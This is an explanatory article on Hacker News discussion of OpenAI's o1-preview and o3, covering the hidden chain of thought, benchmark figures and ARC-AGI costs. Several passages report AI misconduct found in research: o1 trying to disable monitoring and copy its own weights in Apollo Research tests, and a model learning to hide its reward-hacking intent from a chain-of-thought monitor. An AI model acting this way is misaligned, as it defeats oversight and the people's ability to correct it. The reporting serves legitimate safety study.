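# Hacker News and the turn to reasoning models, from o1-preview to o3 (September to December 2024)

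## Background: Hacker News, reasoning models and the ARC-AGI puzzles

Hacker News is a website where programmers and founders of technology companies share and discuss links. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released o1-preview, a language model that writes out a long line of reasoning before it answers. On 20 December it announced a successor, o3, along with high scores on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet had designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. Readers discussed both announcements on the site, and their timestamped comments show what technically minded people thought of the new models in the first hours and days.

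### Hacker News

Paul Graham of the start-up investor Y Combinator opened Hacker News in February 2007 under the name Startup News. Y Combinator still owns and funds the site. According to the *FAQ*, its staff are editorially independent and moderate less when Y Combinator or one of its companies is the topic. In 2024 the most visible moderator was Daniel Gackle, who posts as "dang". The *Guidelines* allow users to submit anything that good hackers would find interesting ("hacker" in the old sense of someone who enjoys tinkering with technology), but exclude most politics, crime and sport.

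Anyone with an account can submit a link. Other users can upvote it, which adds a point, and comment on it. Replies are indented under the comments they answer, so a long thread (the submission and all its comments) becomes a tree of separate arguments. The software ranks submissions on the front page by dividing each one's points by a power of its age, so a new story with few points can rank above an old one with many. It ranks the comments within a thread the same way.

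Hacker News users can't downvote submissions. A reader who thinks an article is wrong can ignore it, argue in the comments, or flag it as breaking the rules, so points measure interest but are a poor measure of agreement. Users with at least 501 "karma", a tally of the votes on their own posts, can downvote comments, which makes the text fade. Flagging requires only 30 karma. Enough flags hide a post from the default view, though other users can vouch for it to bring it back, and moderators review the flags, as Y Combinator's *An Update on Hacker News* explains.

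Luck and software both distort a story's points. One story collected six points over its first two submissions and 437 on its third, all within two days. The site also demotes discussions that it classes as overheated. *How ranking works* (2013), an analysis based on minute-by-minute copies of the front pages, inferred a penalty for any post with at least 40 comments and more comments than upvotes. In one case, an article fell from fifth place to twenty-second the moment it reached 40 comments. The exact rule may have changed since, but a heated discussion can evidently lower a story's rank.

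The o1 announcement of 12 September, "Learning to Reason with LLMs", attracted a great deal of attention on Hacker News, with 1,654 points. That placed it third for 2024 in Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*, a tally of submissions connected with the company, behind the first announcement of the video generator Sora in February (3,647) and the launch of the general-purpose model GPT-4o in May (3,138). The tally is misleading for o3 because it lists only two submissions on the model, at 85 and 30 points. The main discussion was under a page by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs a contest on Chollet's puzzles. That page already had 662 points when Techgarden's *Stay Up-to-Date on the Most Popular Stories and Discussions* (2024) captured the day's top stories on 20 December.

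Far more people read Hacker News than write on it. Around 2022 dang put the audience at about five million users a month, with some 1,300 submissions and 13,000 comments a day. That makes roughly 390,000 comments a month. Even if each came from a different person, only about 8% of users would have commented, and the true share must be a good deal lower.

A thread is a poor opinion poll because commenters choose to take part, many write under pseudonyms, and nobody checks the expertise they claim. Votes also move the comments that earlier readers liked up the page. But a thread does record the arguments that a vocal and mostly technical readership thought worth making at the time, often with supporting calculations. The site closes threads to new comments after two weeks, so nobody could add a correction under a bad forecast a year later.

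### What a reasoning model does

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each one based on all the text so far. If it answers a hard question immediately, it has no room for intermediate work. A chain of thought is that intermediate work, written out. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison described o1 as a specialised extension of an older prompting trick of telling the model to "think step by step". He traced the trick to the May 2022 paper *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*.

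Take the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. An invented chain of thought might run:

> There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, which makes 53. But 15 is a multiple of both, so the total counts it twice. The same goes for 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90. That is 6 too many. 53 − 6 = 47.

Each step the model writes becomes part of the text it uses to produce the next one. Without the later steps, the answer would have been 53.

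Prompting relies on the chains a model already writes. OpenAI instead trained the model to write better ones through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. In its general form, the model attempts the same problem many times, writing a different chain each time, and a checker compares each final answer with the known one. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that chains like those that ended in 47 become more probable and chains like those that ended in 53 become less so. Over many problems, this favours habits such as looking for double counting, even though no programmer wrote that rule. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes to this training o1's ability to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when one fails.

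OpenAI did not publish its training method and showed users a summary of the reasoning instead of the raw text, so outsiders had to guess how the model was trained. One early guess, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), was that rewards came from automatic checks in mathematics and code, and from human labels in looser tasks such as planning. Researchers could study a later model, DeepSeek-R1, in detail. Its training used rewards that a program can verify instead of human labels, as The Decoder's *Go read this to learn how reinforcement learning makes LLMs better* notes.

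Two trends formed the heart of OpenAI's announcement. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning, and it also rose with more test-time compute, the computation that a model uses while it answers. OpenAI plotted both on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, with compute on a logarithmic scale. ARC Prize read the test-time chart as a log-linear relationship, roughly

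accuracy ≈ a + b × log(compute)

where a and b are constants. Every tenfold increase in compute then adds the same number of percentage points, until the score nears its ceiling. Suppose the gain were 15 points (an invented figure). Thirty points would cost a hundred times the compute, and 45 points a thousand times.

Brute-force search produces the same curve, so ARC Prize did not take it as a sign of approaching general intelligence. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had already found this curve on ARC-AGI. He had GPT-4o write 2,048 candidate programs for each puzzle, tested them against the puzzle's worked examples, and scored 43%. ARC Prize also concluded that once a model can use a variable amount of compute on a question, a score is incomplete without the compute budget. OpenAI's announcement gave no efficiency figures.

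### OpenAI's launch figures

In September, OpenAI published results for two models but released only one of them, so the table lists them separately. In a majority vote, the model answers each question 64 times and its most common answer counts as its final answer.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview (released) | o1 (unreleased) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024, single answer | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
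| AIME 2024, majority vote | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, single answer | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, majority vote | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% |
| Codeforces rating (percentile) | 808 (11th) | 1,258 (62nd) | 1,673 (89th) |

GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Codeforces is a site for programming competitions. OpenAI simulated its contests, allowing ten submissions per problem.

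OpenAI opened its post by saying that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on Codeforces and among the top 500 students in the United States on AIME. Both claims are about the full o1, which was not released to the public until 5 December. The top-500 claim is based on a score of 13.9 out of 15, which o1 reached when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 sampled answers to each problem. With one answer per problem, o1 averaged 11.1.

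The new model available in ChatGPT on launch day was o1-preview, which solved fewer than half of the AIME problems on a single try but still scored almost five times as high as GPT-4o. On GPQA, o1-preview came close to the unreleased o1, and was marginally ahead under majority voting. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the GPQA questions and reported that o1 beat them, but added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects. In blind comparisons, OpenAI's human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some ordinary writing and language tasks.

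### The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles

On 13 September ARC Prize reported results that did not fit well with the others from that week. On the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, o1-preview scored 18%, GPT-4o scored 5%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lacked this kind of training, scored 14%. On the public evaluation tasks, o1-preview and Sonnet both scored about 21%, but o1-preview took 4.2 minutes per task and Sonnet took 0.3. ARC Prize suggested that o1 did well when it could reuse familiar patterns of reasoning and struggled when it had to put together new ones.

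Chollet had built the test around that distinction. In a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, written while he was a researcher at Google, he argued that skill at a particular task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data. Better evidence is how efficiently a system picks up a skill that nobody prepared it for. Testing this requires problems that no one can rehearse, so every ARC task follows a different rule. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) explain in *ARC Prize 2024* that the tasks assume only knowledge that children typically acquire before the age of four: the persistence of objects as units, basic geometry and small whole numbers.

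ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives a very small example. Each of its three demonstrations starts with a two-by-two grid that has one coloured cell and three blank ones, and in the matching output all four cells have that colour. The test grid also has one coloured cell, but in a colour and a corner that none of the demonstrations used. The right answer is a grid filled with the new colour. A person sees this at a glance, while a program that had only stored the demonstrations would have no matching answer to retrieve. Most tasks are harder, and grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible values per cell. The median task has three demonstrations. The solver gets two attempts at each test grid, and every cell must be correct for an answer to count.

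ARC-AGI-1 comes in four sets:

- Public training: 400 easy tasks that anyone can download and learn from.
- Public evaluation: 400 harder tasks, also open to all.
- Semi-private: 100 unpublished tasks for testing commercial models. ARC Prize has to send these tasks to the companies' servers, so they could leak, hence the name.
- Private: 100 tasks that ARC Prize keeps entirely to itself and uses for the contest.

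The contest offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85% on the private set. An entry had to finish all 100 tasks in under 12 hours on one graphics processor, without an internet connection, and a team had to publish its code to win. These terms excluded any model that runs on a company's own servers. o3 later scored above 85% on the semi-private set, with 87.5%, but was not eligible for the prize. No team won the prize in 2024, although the best score on the private set rose from 33% to 55.5% during the year.

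How 85% compares with human ability depends on who is tested and how they are scored. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%. Chollet and colleagues also cite a New York University study that gave each public evaluation task to ten online workers. It found that 99% of the tasks were solved by at least one worker, a much more generous measure than the workers' average score.

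The test had known weaknesses before o3. In 2020, contestants' brute-force program searches together solved 49% of the private tasks, and ARC Prize conceded that a large part of the set therefore did little to measure general intelligence. The private tasks had also stayed the same since 2019, through about 10,000 submissions, so contestants could tune their programs to them by trial and error. There were also hints that the sets differed in difficulty, in which case semi-private and private scores are not strictly comparable.

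### Two meanings of AGI

OpenAI and Chollet both describe their goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), but OpenAI defines it by output and Chollet by learning. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under Chollet's 2019 definition, as he and his colleagues restate it, an AGI can efficiently acquire new skills and solve novel problems for which nobody explicitly designed or trained it.

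A system could meet one definition of AGI without meeting the other. A system trained separately on every common occupation might satisfy the charter yet be unable to solve unfamiliar problems, and Chollet would not call it AGI. A fast learner with no professional knowledge would fit Chollet's definition but not the charter's. In December 2024, in a passage that Willison quoted, Chollet wrote that passing ARC-AGI "does not equate to achieving AGI". He wrote that AGI would be here when people found it impossible to invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

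## September to early December 2024: o1-preview and its hidden chain of thought

When o1-preview appeared in ChatGPT on 12 September, users saw a model-written summary of its reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. Developers using OpenAI's programming interface (the API) received only the answer, without a summary, and were charged for reasoning tokens they could not read.

### OpenAI's reasons

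OpenAI explained in its launch post why it hid the chain of thought. If the chain is legible and faithfully reflects how the model reaches its answer, someone can monitor it for warning signs, such as a plan to manipulate the user. This works only if training has not taught the model to make its chain look good, so OpenAI said it could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the chain. But a chain without that training may contain things that a company would not want its customers to read, so OpenAI hid it. The company said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring. It acknowledged that hiding the chain had disadvantages, and said it had taught the model to repeat any useful ideas from the chain in its answer.

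The reason for leaving the chain untrained is that penalising what a model writes there can teach it to hide misbehaviour. If training penalises every chain in which the model writes that it will cheat on a coding test, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes the general point that ordinary reinforcement learning shapes the chain only through its contribution to a rewarded final answer, so the chain may still contain what the outputs are penalised for showing, including an intent to misbehave. OpenAI researchers ran roughly the coding experiment in March 2025. Under a penalty for suspicious reasoning, their model learned to keep cheating without writing down its intention.

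There are strong reasons to leave the chain of thought untrained, but they are much weaker as reasons to hide it. Users do not change the model's weights by reading the chain, and OpenAI could have displayed it with a warning and still kept it out of the reward.

Hiding the chain of thought does offer it some indirect protection. Users who see the chain will judge it along with the answer, and their ratings may end up in later training. Embarrassing screenshots also give a company a reason to clean up the text. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which displayed the reasoning of its R1 model, scored the whole response for harmlessness in the last stage of training, including the reasoning. But a company can choose not to clean up the text even if it shows it, and it can give outside researchers access even if it hides the text from the public. Asimov's Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*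 argues that the choice to show or hide reasoning is more than technical, because it determines whether users and outside auditors can understand the systems they rely on or have to evaluate. OpenAI used monitoring to justify its arrangement, but that arrangement allowed only OpenAI to do the monitoring.

Another part of the launch post seems to conflict with the argument, because it describes what sounds a lot like training policy compliance onto the chain. OpenAI said that it had taught o1-preview its safety rules and how to reason about them, and credited this with raising the share of safe responses to its more challenging harmful prompts from 71.4% for GPT-4o to 93.4%. OpenAI's fuller account of the method in December, under the name "deliberative alignment", partly resolves the conflict. The model first imitates chains that cite the safety rules. During the reinforcement learning that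 follows, OpenAI hides the chain from the safety grader, so the model gets no reward for a chain that merely looks compliant.

The commercial argument, by contrast, does require hiding the text. A rival can train its own model to imitate a stronger one's output (distillation), and a model learns far more from a full chain of thought than from the answer alone. Willison understood "competitive advantage" in this sense on launch day. In January 2025, DeepSeek showed how well distillation works by training small existing models on chains written by R1. One with seven billion parameters solved 55.5% of the AIME 2024 problems on a single try, against 44.6% for o1-preview. A competitor with enough raw o1 chains could therefore plausibly have copied much of what made o1 valuable.

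### Unseen tokens, wrong guesses and warning emails

One of the top comments in the Hacker News release thread quoted OpenAI's explanation, then gave a history of the company's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That history makes the "open" in OpenAI's name easy to criticize. The company eventually published GPT-2's weights, sold access to GPT-3 without releasing its weights, kept even GPT-4's architecture secret, and began withholding part of the output with o1.

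*OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* (2024) notes that Anthropic had been generating some hidden thinking tokens in the months before o1-preview, though OpenAI took the practice much further.

Willison put the developer's complaint most clearly in his notes, which had their own thread. He called it a big step backwards to run a complex prompt and have key details of how the model handled it hidden from him. Developers also had to pay for the hidden tokens, which OpenAI billed as output. OpenAI suggested allowing about 25,000 of them for prompts that benefit from reasoning. At o1-preview's price of $60 per million output tokens, using the full allowance would cost $1.50 before the answer began, and the developer could not tell whether the model had made progress on the problem or just repeated itself.

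Because OpenAI hid the text, readers also had to guess what it was. In a later discussion of o1, one commenter believed that the model reasoned in an internal code, which the interface translated into English. That was probably wrong. The programmer Armin Ronacher explained on his blog in August 2026 that reasoning traces are ordinary text, and that software uses special markers to separate them from the answer. Another commenter in the same discussion suspected that o1 could not see its own earlier reasoning. This was a better guess, since OpenAI's API discarded the reasoning tokens after each turn of a conversation.

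Some people tried to get the model to reveal its reasoning, and OpenAI responded with warning emails. Frank Landymore of the news site Futurism, citing a report by Ars Technica, wrote that the emails told users their requests had broken the rules and that further violations could mean "loss of access to GPT-4o with Reasoning". He presented the threat as a glaring example of how far OpenAI had moved from its early support for open source. Some recipients said they had only used the phrase "reasoning trace" or asked about the model's reasoning. A manager of Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for generative AI complained that the warnings hindered his safety testing.

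The warning emails are hard to justify on the safety argument alone. A user who extracts a chain of thought does not train the model on it, and an outside tester who finds something alarming in one is doing what OpenAI said monitoring was for. The warnings make more sense as protection against distillation.

### What early users found

The top comment in the release thread came from a user who had used GPT-4 in April to work out a kitchen fan's Bluetooth protocol, so that the fan could be connected to the home-automation software Home Assistant. GPT-4 helped, but could not find how the fan encoded its remaining running time in one mode. Given the same prompt in September, both o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini found the pattern by a slightly different method from the user's, and worked out that the two methods were equivalent. GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4.

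This is only one problem, and people are more likely to post a striking success than a dull failure. It is still better evidence than most first impressions, because the commenter already knew the answer, kept the prompt fixed and included an older model for comparison. The problem also suited o1 well, since the prompt contained everything needed to solve it and guesses could be checked against the data.

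The mathematician Terence Tao reached a more mixed verdict that week. He gave o1 a vaguely worded question whose answer depended on recognising Cramér's theorem. Earlier models had mentioned some relevant concepts and then made up the details, while o1 identified the theorem and gave a satisfactory answer. On a harder problem it could reach a full solution with a lot of prompting, but it did not come up with the key ideas itself and made some serious mistakes. Tao compared the experience to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. He meant this as an improvement on earlier models, though people often quoted it as a put-down. He thought that one or two more rounds of progress might be enough to reach the level of a competent student, which was if anything too cautious given what AI has since done in mathematics.

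The top comment in the thread on Willison's notes was less favourable. The commenter found that o1-preview still invented libraries and functions, particularly on subjects with little coverage online. When corrected, it apologised and then made the same kind of mistake again. In another highly ranked comment, a reader objected to a remark by Jason Wei, an OpenAI researcher who had worked on the models. Wei had said that o1's strong exam results did not necessarily translate into something a user could feel, and that "we all need to find harder prompts". The reader thought the effort would be better spent on problems people already had than on hunting for prompts that showed the model at its best.

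The fan's view is compatible with the invented libraries. More reasoning helps when the model can derive the answer or check it against something, but it can't supply the name of a function the model never learned. In September 2024, o1-preview had no search tool to look one up.

The commenter a-dub asked whether o1 was just the familiar chain of thought, but built into the training data, the training process and the way the model ran. Another user, ttul, replied with a pasted answer, including citations, from the AI search engine Perplexity. When bn-l pointed out that this did not answer the question, ttul wrote their own reply, saying that o1 was far more than chain of thought and relied on "a specialized model or collection of models".

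The original question was closer to the truth than either reply. In December, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan (2024) reported in *late o1 thoughts* that many people believed, without confirmation, that o1 was GPT-4o with further training. DeepSeek-R1 later showed that a single model trained to reason at length, rather than a collection of specialised models, could match o1 on many tests. But a-dub's "just" understated the effect of the training. A model without it solved 9% of the AIME problems, while one with it solved 45%.

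### How to misread a 42% score

On 30 October OpenAI published SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that each have a single correct answer, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" and "What is the name of the women's liberal arts college in Cambridge, Massachusetts?" GPT-4o answered 38% correctly and o1-preview 42%.

The first comment in the Hacker News thread was from a user called brap, who was amazed that even o1-preview got most things wrong and said this matched their own experience with language models. A user called zone411, who had built a similar test, replied that nobody should treat the score as a general error rate. OpenAI had picked the questions because models failed on them. Someone else quoted the rule that a question writer could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from a model was incorrect.

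For example, suppose a model always answers 900 out of 1,000 questions correctly and gets the other 100 right half the time. Its accuracy is 95%. If a test keeps only the questions that the model fails at least once in four tries, all 900 easy questions drop out and about 94 of the hard ones remain. The model then scores around 50%, even though it is no worse than before, because the questions it always answers correctly have been removed.

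Even within the test, "most things" was slightly off. Another commenter, bcherry, noticed that o1-preview declined to answer 9% of the questions, up from 1% for GPT-4o. It got 49% of all questions wrong, compared with 61% for GPT-4o, and a little over half of those it attempted. Two thirds of the fall in wrong answers came from more declined questions, and only one third from more correct answers. o1-mini declined 28% of the questions, against 1% for GPT-4o mini.

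SimpleQA is better suited to comparing models than to measuring how often they err in ordinary use. Even in comparisons, a newer model with different gaps in its knowledge may score too high on the test, because the question writers chose questions that OpenAI's older models got wrong. The results did support the complaint about invented libraries, since o1-preview was only a little better than its predecessor on obscure facts. As the commenter sebzim4500 pointed out, OpenAI had never advertised o1-preview as better at recall.

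Brap also asked why companies were trying to put all human knowledge into one model instead of teaching it to look things up. Models that look things up on the web while they reason became standard in 2025.

### $200 a month and a safety report

OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December, together with ChatGPT Pro, a subscription that cost $200 a month, compared with $20 for the ordinary one. ChatGPT Pro offered unlimited use of o1 and a "pro mode" that used more computation for each answer.

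At OpenAI's own API prices, the $200 monthly Pro subscription was a bargain for heavy users. The same amount would buy about 133 o1 requests that each used 25,000 reasoning tokens, or between four and five a day. When OpenAI began selling o1-pro through the API in 2025, it charged $600 per million output tokens, which Willison noted was ten times the price of o1. At that rate, 14 such requests would cost more than a month's subscription. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was losing money on Pro because people used it more than expected.

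In a later Hacker News discussion of o1, bionhoward raised an objection that a low price per request would not resolve, arguing that the long-term terms mattered far more than the model's performance. In bionhoward's view, intelligent people were paying OpenAI to help train their own replacements while agreeing not to compete with the company, and Pro subscribers were paying extra to do so.

On the same day, OpenAI (2024) updated the *OpenAI o1 System Card*, its safety report on the model. OpenAI's rules allowed it to deploy a model only if its risk score after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and o1 scored medium. Results from an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, drew the most attention. In one test, Apollo led o1 to believe that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal and that its actions were monitored, and o1 tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of runs. In another, o1 found out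 that a new model would replace it, and in 2% of runs it tried to copy what it took to be its own weights.

It is easy to read too much into these numbers, for much the same reason as with the SimpleQA score. Apollo designed the scenarios to bring out scheming, and some of its prompts told the model to pursue its goal at all costs. Apollo wanted to find out whether o1 was capable of trying to sabotage oversight, and the 5% result shows that it was, but it doesn't measure how often o1 would do so in normal use.

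The card also reported what OpenAI had found by monitoring the chains, which was relevant to the company's argument for hiding them. An automated monitor flagged 0.17% of o1's responses as deceptive. OpenAI's September card for o1-preview had reported a rate of about 0.8% from a similar check. Outsiders could not verify either figure because they could not see the chains.

### What companies show now

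DeepSeek released a preview of R1 on 20 November 2024, shortly before the full release of o1. Unlike o1, it displayed its chain of thought as it wrote it. The finished model and its weights followed in January 2025. OpenAI responded on 6 February by giving ChatGPT users fuller summaries of o3-mini's reasoning, though still not the raw text. A few days earlier, its chief product officer, Kevin Weil, had stated the commercial argument for hiding the raw text more plainly than OpenAI had in September. He said that showing everything would lead to distillation by competitors, but that users wanted to see more.

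Google and Anthropic both showed their models' raw reasoning in early 2025, but despite competition, both switched to summaries that May.

OpenAI's post had proposed monitoring the chain of thought on the assumption that it was faithful and legible. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether such chains are faithful. *Reasoning for No Reason* (2025) describes how they gave models the same questions with and without a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, another model checked whether the chain mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. A chain that mentions nothing improper is therefore weak evidence that nothing improper influenced the answer.

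OpenAI's own study, in December 2025, was more encouraging. Across 13 evaluations in 24 environments, a monitor that could read the chain of thought caught far more than one that saw only actions and final answers. Longer chains were generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale OpenAI then used did not seem to make them much harder to monitor. Together, the two studies suggest that chains of thought are useful to read but should not be trusted on their own, and neither study gives a reason to hide them from users.

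Legibility may be the harder condition to maintain. In a mid-2026 Hacker News thread about Anthropic's summaries, the user ekidd posted a sample of the company's Mythos model reasoning about a game of solitaire. The sample was a dense string of card symbols, arrows and capitals that few people could follow.

The argument in that thread had changed little in almost two years. One user, msp26, complained that customers pay for tokens they can't read. TeMPOraL answered that customers do not buy the tokens, which are only a way to meter usage. The thread's author wanted the raw text to measure whether the model's performance drifted over time. The commenter irthomasthomas refused to use models with hidden reasoning, because a malicious web page might redirect the model during its reasoning and the summary might not mention it. Others replied, correctly, that any tool running on the user's own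 machine has to be visible there, but this doesn't cover searches that run on the company's servers.

The defenders also had better arguments than in 2024. One user, runeblaze, said hiding the text makes distillation harder, stops people from tampering with the reasoning, and spares ordinary users from reading fairly deranged prose. Another found summaries more useful than the full chain for everyday work. These are decent reasons to show a summary by default, but only preventing distillation explains why a developer who asks for the raw text can't have it.

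As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all still show summaries instead of the raw chain of thought. Anthropic says in its documentation that this keeps the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse", and most commenters in the 2026 thread took "misuse" to mean distillation. Developers can store the reasoning in encrypted form and send it back to the model, but they can't read it. Anyone who wants the full text has to use a model with open weights, such as DeepSeek's. According to OpenAI's note on the original announcement, o1-preview has since been retired from the API. Almost none of the people who paid for its answers in September 2024 have read the chains behind them.

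## 20 December 2024: o3's ARC-AGI scores and what they cost

OpenAI announced o3 on the last of its "12 Days of OpenAI" livestreams, on 20 December, fifteen days after it released the full o1. The public could not use the model yet. ARC Prize had tested an early version, which it now calls o3-preview, and presented the results on the livestream with Altman and Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research.

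### Scores before and after

OpenAI's models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 until the company began training them to reason. Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, posted a list of their scores, which Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI reproduced in *OpenAI's o3* (Interconnects, 2024). GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4 2% in 2023 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. Among the reasoning models, o1-preview scored 21%, o1 at its "high" setting 32%, and o1 pro about 50%.

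The list mixes scores from two sets of puzzles. o1-preview's 21% is from the public evaluation tasks, while GPT-4o's 5% is from the semi-private set, where ARC Prize had measured o1-preview at 18% in September. The usual summary of o3, a jump from 5% to 87.5%, also leaves out the models in between. If the rough figure for o1 pro is right, OpenAI had made more than half of that gain before it announced o3.

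At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested o3-preview in two settings, one with six attempts (samples) at each task and one with 1,024. The scores and token counts below come from Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024).

| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Total tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-private (100) | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million |
| Semi-private (100) | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion |
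| Public evaluation (400) | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million |
| Public evaluation (400) | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion |

With only 100 semi-private tasks, those two scores have a margin of error of roughly six to eight points either way from chance alone. Melanie Mitchell (2024) argued in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that 100 tasks are too few for strong conclusions. That many tasks are enough to show that o3-preview was far better than o1 at its high setting, but not to show precisely where it stood relative to the 85% threshold.

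o3-preview did somewhat better on the public tasks, whose answers anyone can find online. This doesn't show that it had memorised them. ARC Prize already suspected that the public tasks were easier, as it explained in ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. The winning program from 2020, which involved no language model, had scored 39% on them and 17% on the semi-private set. o3-preview's gaps were only seven and four points. But if the semi-private tasks had leaked during ARC Prize's tests of earlier OpenAI models, this comparison could not have detected it.

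Chollet also reported in the same post that a large ensemble of contestants' cheap programs could by then solve 81% of the private tasks, a result that drew less notice. ARC-AGI-1 was evidently close to the end of its usefulness even without o3.

### What the extra samples did

ARC Prize reported the number of samples but not how OpenAI turned them into an answer. Mitchell and Lambert both assumed a majority vote, which OpenAI had used for some of its September o1 figures.

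Suppose a model finds the right grid in 30% of its attempts, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. With six samples, there is a 12% chance that the right grid never appears. With 1,024, it should appear about 307 times and the most common wrong answer at most about 102 times, so the right grid easily wins the vote. But drawing more samples doesn't help on a puzzle where the model's most common answer is wrong.

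The timings fit this reading. On the semi-private set, the 1,024-sample run used 170 times as many tokens as the 6-sample run but took only about ten times as long per task (13.8 minutes against 1.3), which means many samples must have run in parallel. The extra computation raised the score by 11.8 percentage points, or about five points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Even then, o3 failed some public tasks that people find easy. One required drawing lines between blue squares and coloring blue any rectangle that a line crossed.

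Chollet denied that the scores were "just the result of applying brute force compute", and ARC Prize's estimate from September gives some support for this. Beating ARC-AGI-1 by generating candidate programs with GPT-4o, as Greenblatt had done, was expected to take over 100 million programs per puzzle. o3-preview needed 1,024 attempts, though each was much longer than a typical program. Mitchell had also used the phrase "brute-force compute", but withdrew it in favour of "heuristic search" because a trained model selected what to try. She still thought that using so much computation went against the purpose of the test.

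### The price of a puzzle

News reports and ARC Prize's own pages give costs ranging from about $3,400 to over $30,000 a puzzle for the same run, with the same amount of computation. OpenAI did not sell o3-preview, so ARC Prize used another model's price to estimate the cost, and it has twice changed which model it uses.

On the semi-private set, the 1,024-sample run used 5.7 billion tokens on 100 tasks, or 57 million per task. At o1's price of $60 per million output tokens, the cost is 57 × $60 = $3,420 per task. The table gives the cost of all four runs at each of the three prices ARC Prize has used.

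| Run | Cost per task at $60 (o1) | At $600 (o1-pro) | At $80 (o3-pro) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-private, 6 samples | $20 | $201 | $27 |
| Semi-private, 1,024 samples | $3,420 | $34,200 | $4,560 |
| Public, 6 samples | $17 | $167 | $22 |
| Public, 1,024 samples | $1,425 | $14,250 | $1,900 |

In December 2024 ARC Prize gave dollar figures only for the 6-sample runs. It withheld the costs of the larger runs because OpenAI had not set a price, but disclosed that they had used roughly 172 times the computation. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, multiplied the $6,677 cost of the public 6-sample run by 172 and got about $1.15 million for the larger one. Mitchell put the whole evaluation at over $1 million and called this a lot of money for "100 little puzzles". At the same price per token, those 100 puzzles cost about $342,000, and all 500 puzzles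 about $912,000.

On 24 March 2025 ARC Prize switched to using o1-pro's price, which multiplied every figure by ten and led to the $30,000 headlines. Knoop told TechCrunch that o1-pro was a closer match because of how much test-time compute it used, but was "still a proxy" (republished by BusinessGhana as *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*). On 10 December 2025 ARC Prize changed the price again, to the $80 that OpenAI charged for o3-pro, which reversed most of the increase.

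Using o1-pro's price probably made the run look too expensive. If o1-pro's high price per token already covered several parallel attempts at each answer, as Lambert's account suggests, applying it to a token count that included every sample would charge for those attempts twice. The $80 price may also be wrong, because it belongs to a later product. None of the three figures shows what OpenAI spent, since retail prices include a margin and ARC Prize never saw the company's costs. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task.

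ARC Prize's current table still lists the public 6-sample run at the o1-pro price, $66,772 in total or $167 a task. At $80 per million tokens, the total should be about $8,880. The error makes a public puzzle appear to cost six times as much as a semi-private one, although it used fewer tokens.

The token counts for the public set are also odd. The 1,024-sample run should have used about 171 times as many tokens as the 6-sample run, and on the semi-private set it did. On the public set, the reported 9.5 billion tokens are only about 86 times the smaller run's 111 million, almost exactly half the expected ratio. OpenAI may have drawn only 512 samples per public task, or someone may have entered the wrong total. ARC Prize didn't explain the difference in its post, so the public 1,024-sample cost could be too low by a factor of two. The mismatch is also why Willison's estimate was twice the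 $570,000 implied by the token count.

### What the $10,000 limit covered

ARC Prize capped spending on its public leaderboard because anyone with a data centre could otherwise solve the puzzles by exhaustive search. In 2024 the cap, which Lambert quoted, was $10,000 per entrant for all 500 tasks, public and semi-private together.

At o1's price, the two 6-sample runs cost about $8,700 in total, under the original $10,000 cap on their combined cost, so the 75.7% score qualified and took first place. The same runs would cost about $87,000 at o1-pro's price and about $11,600 at o3-pro's, both over that cap. ARC Prize now applies the cap to each run separately, and the semi-private run, at $2,680, is well under it.

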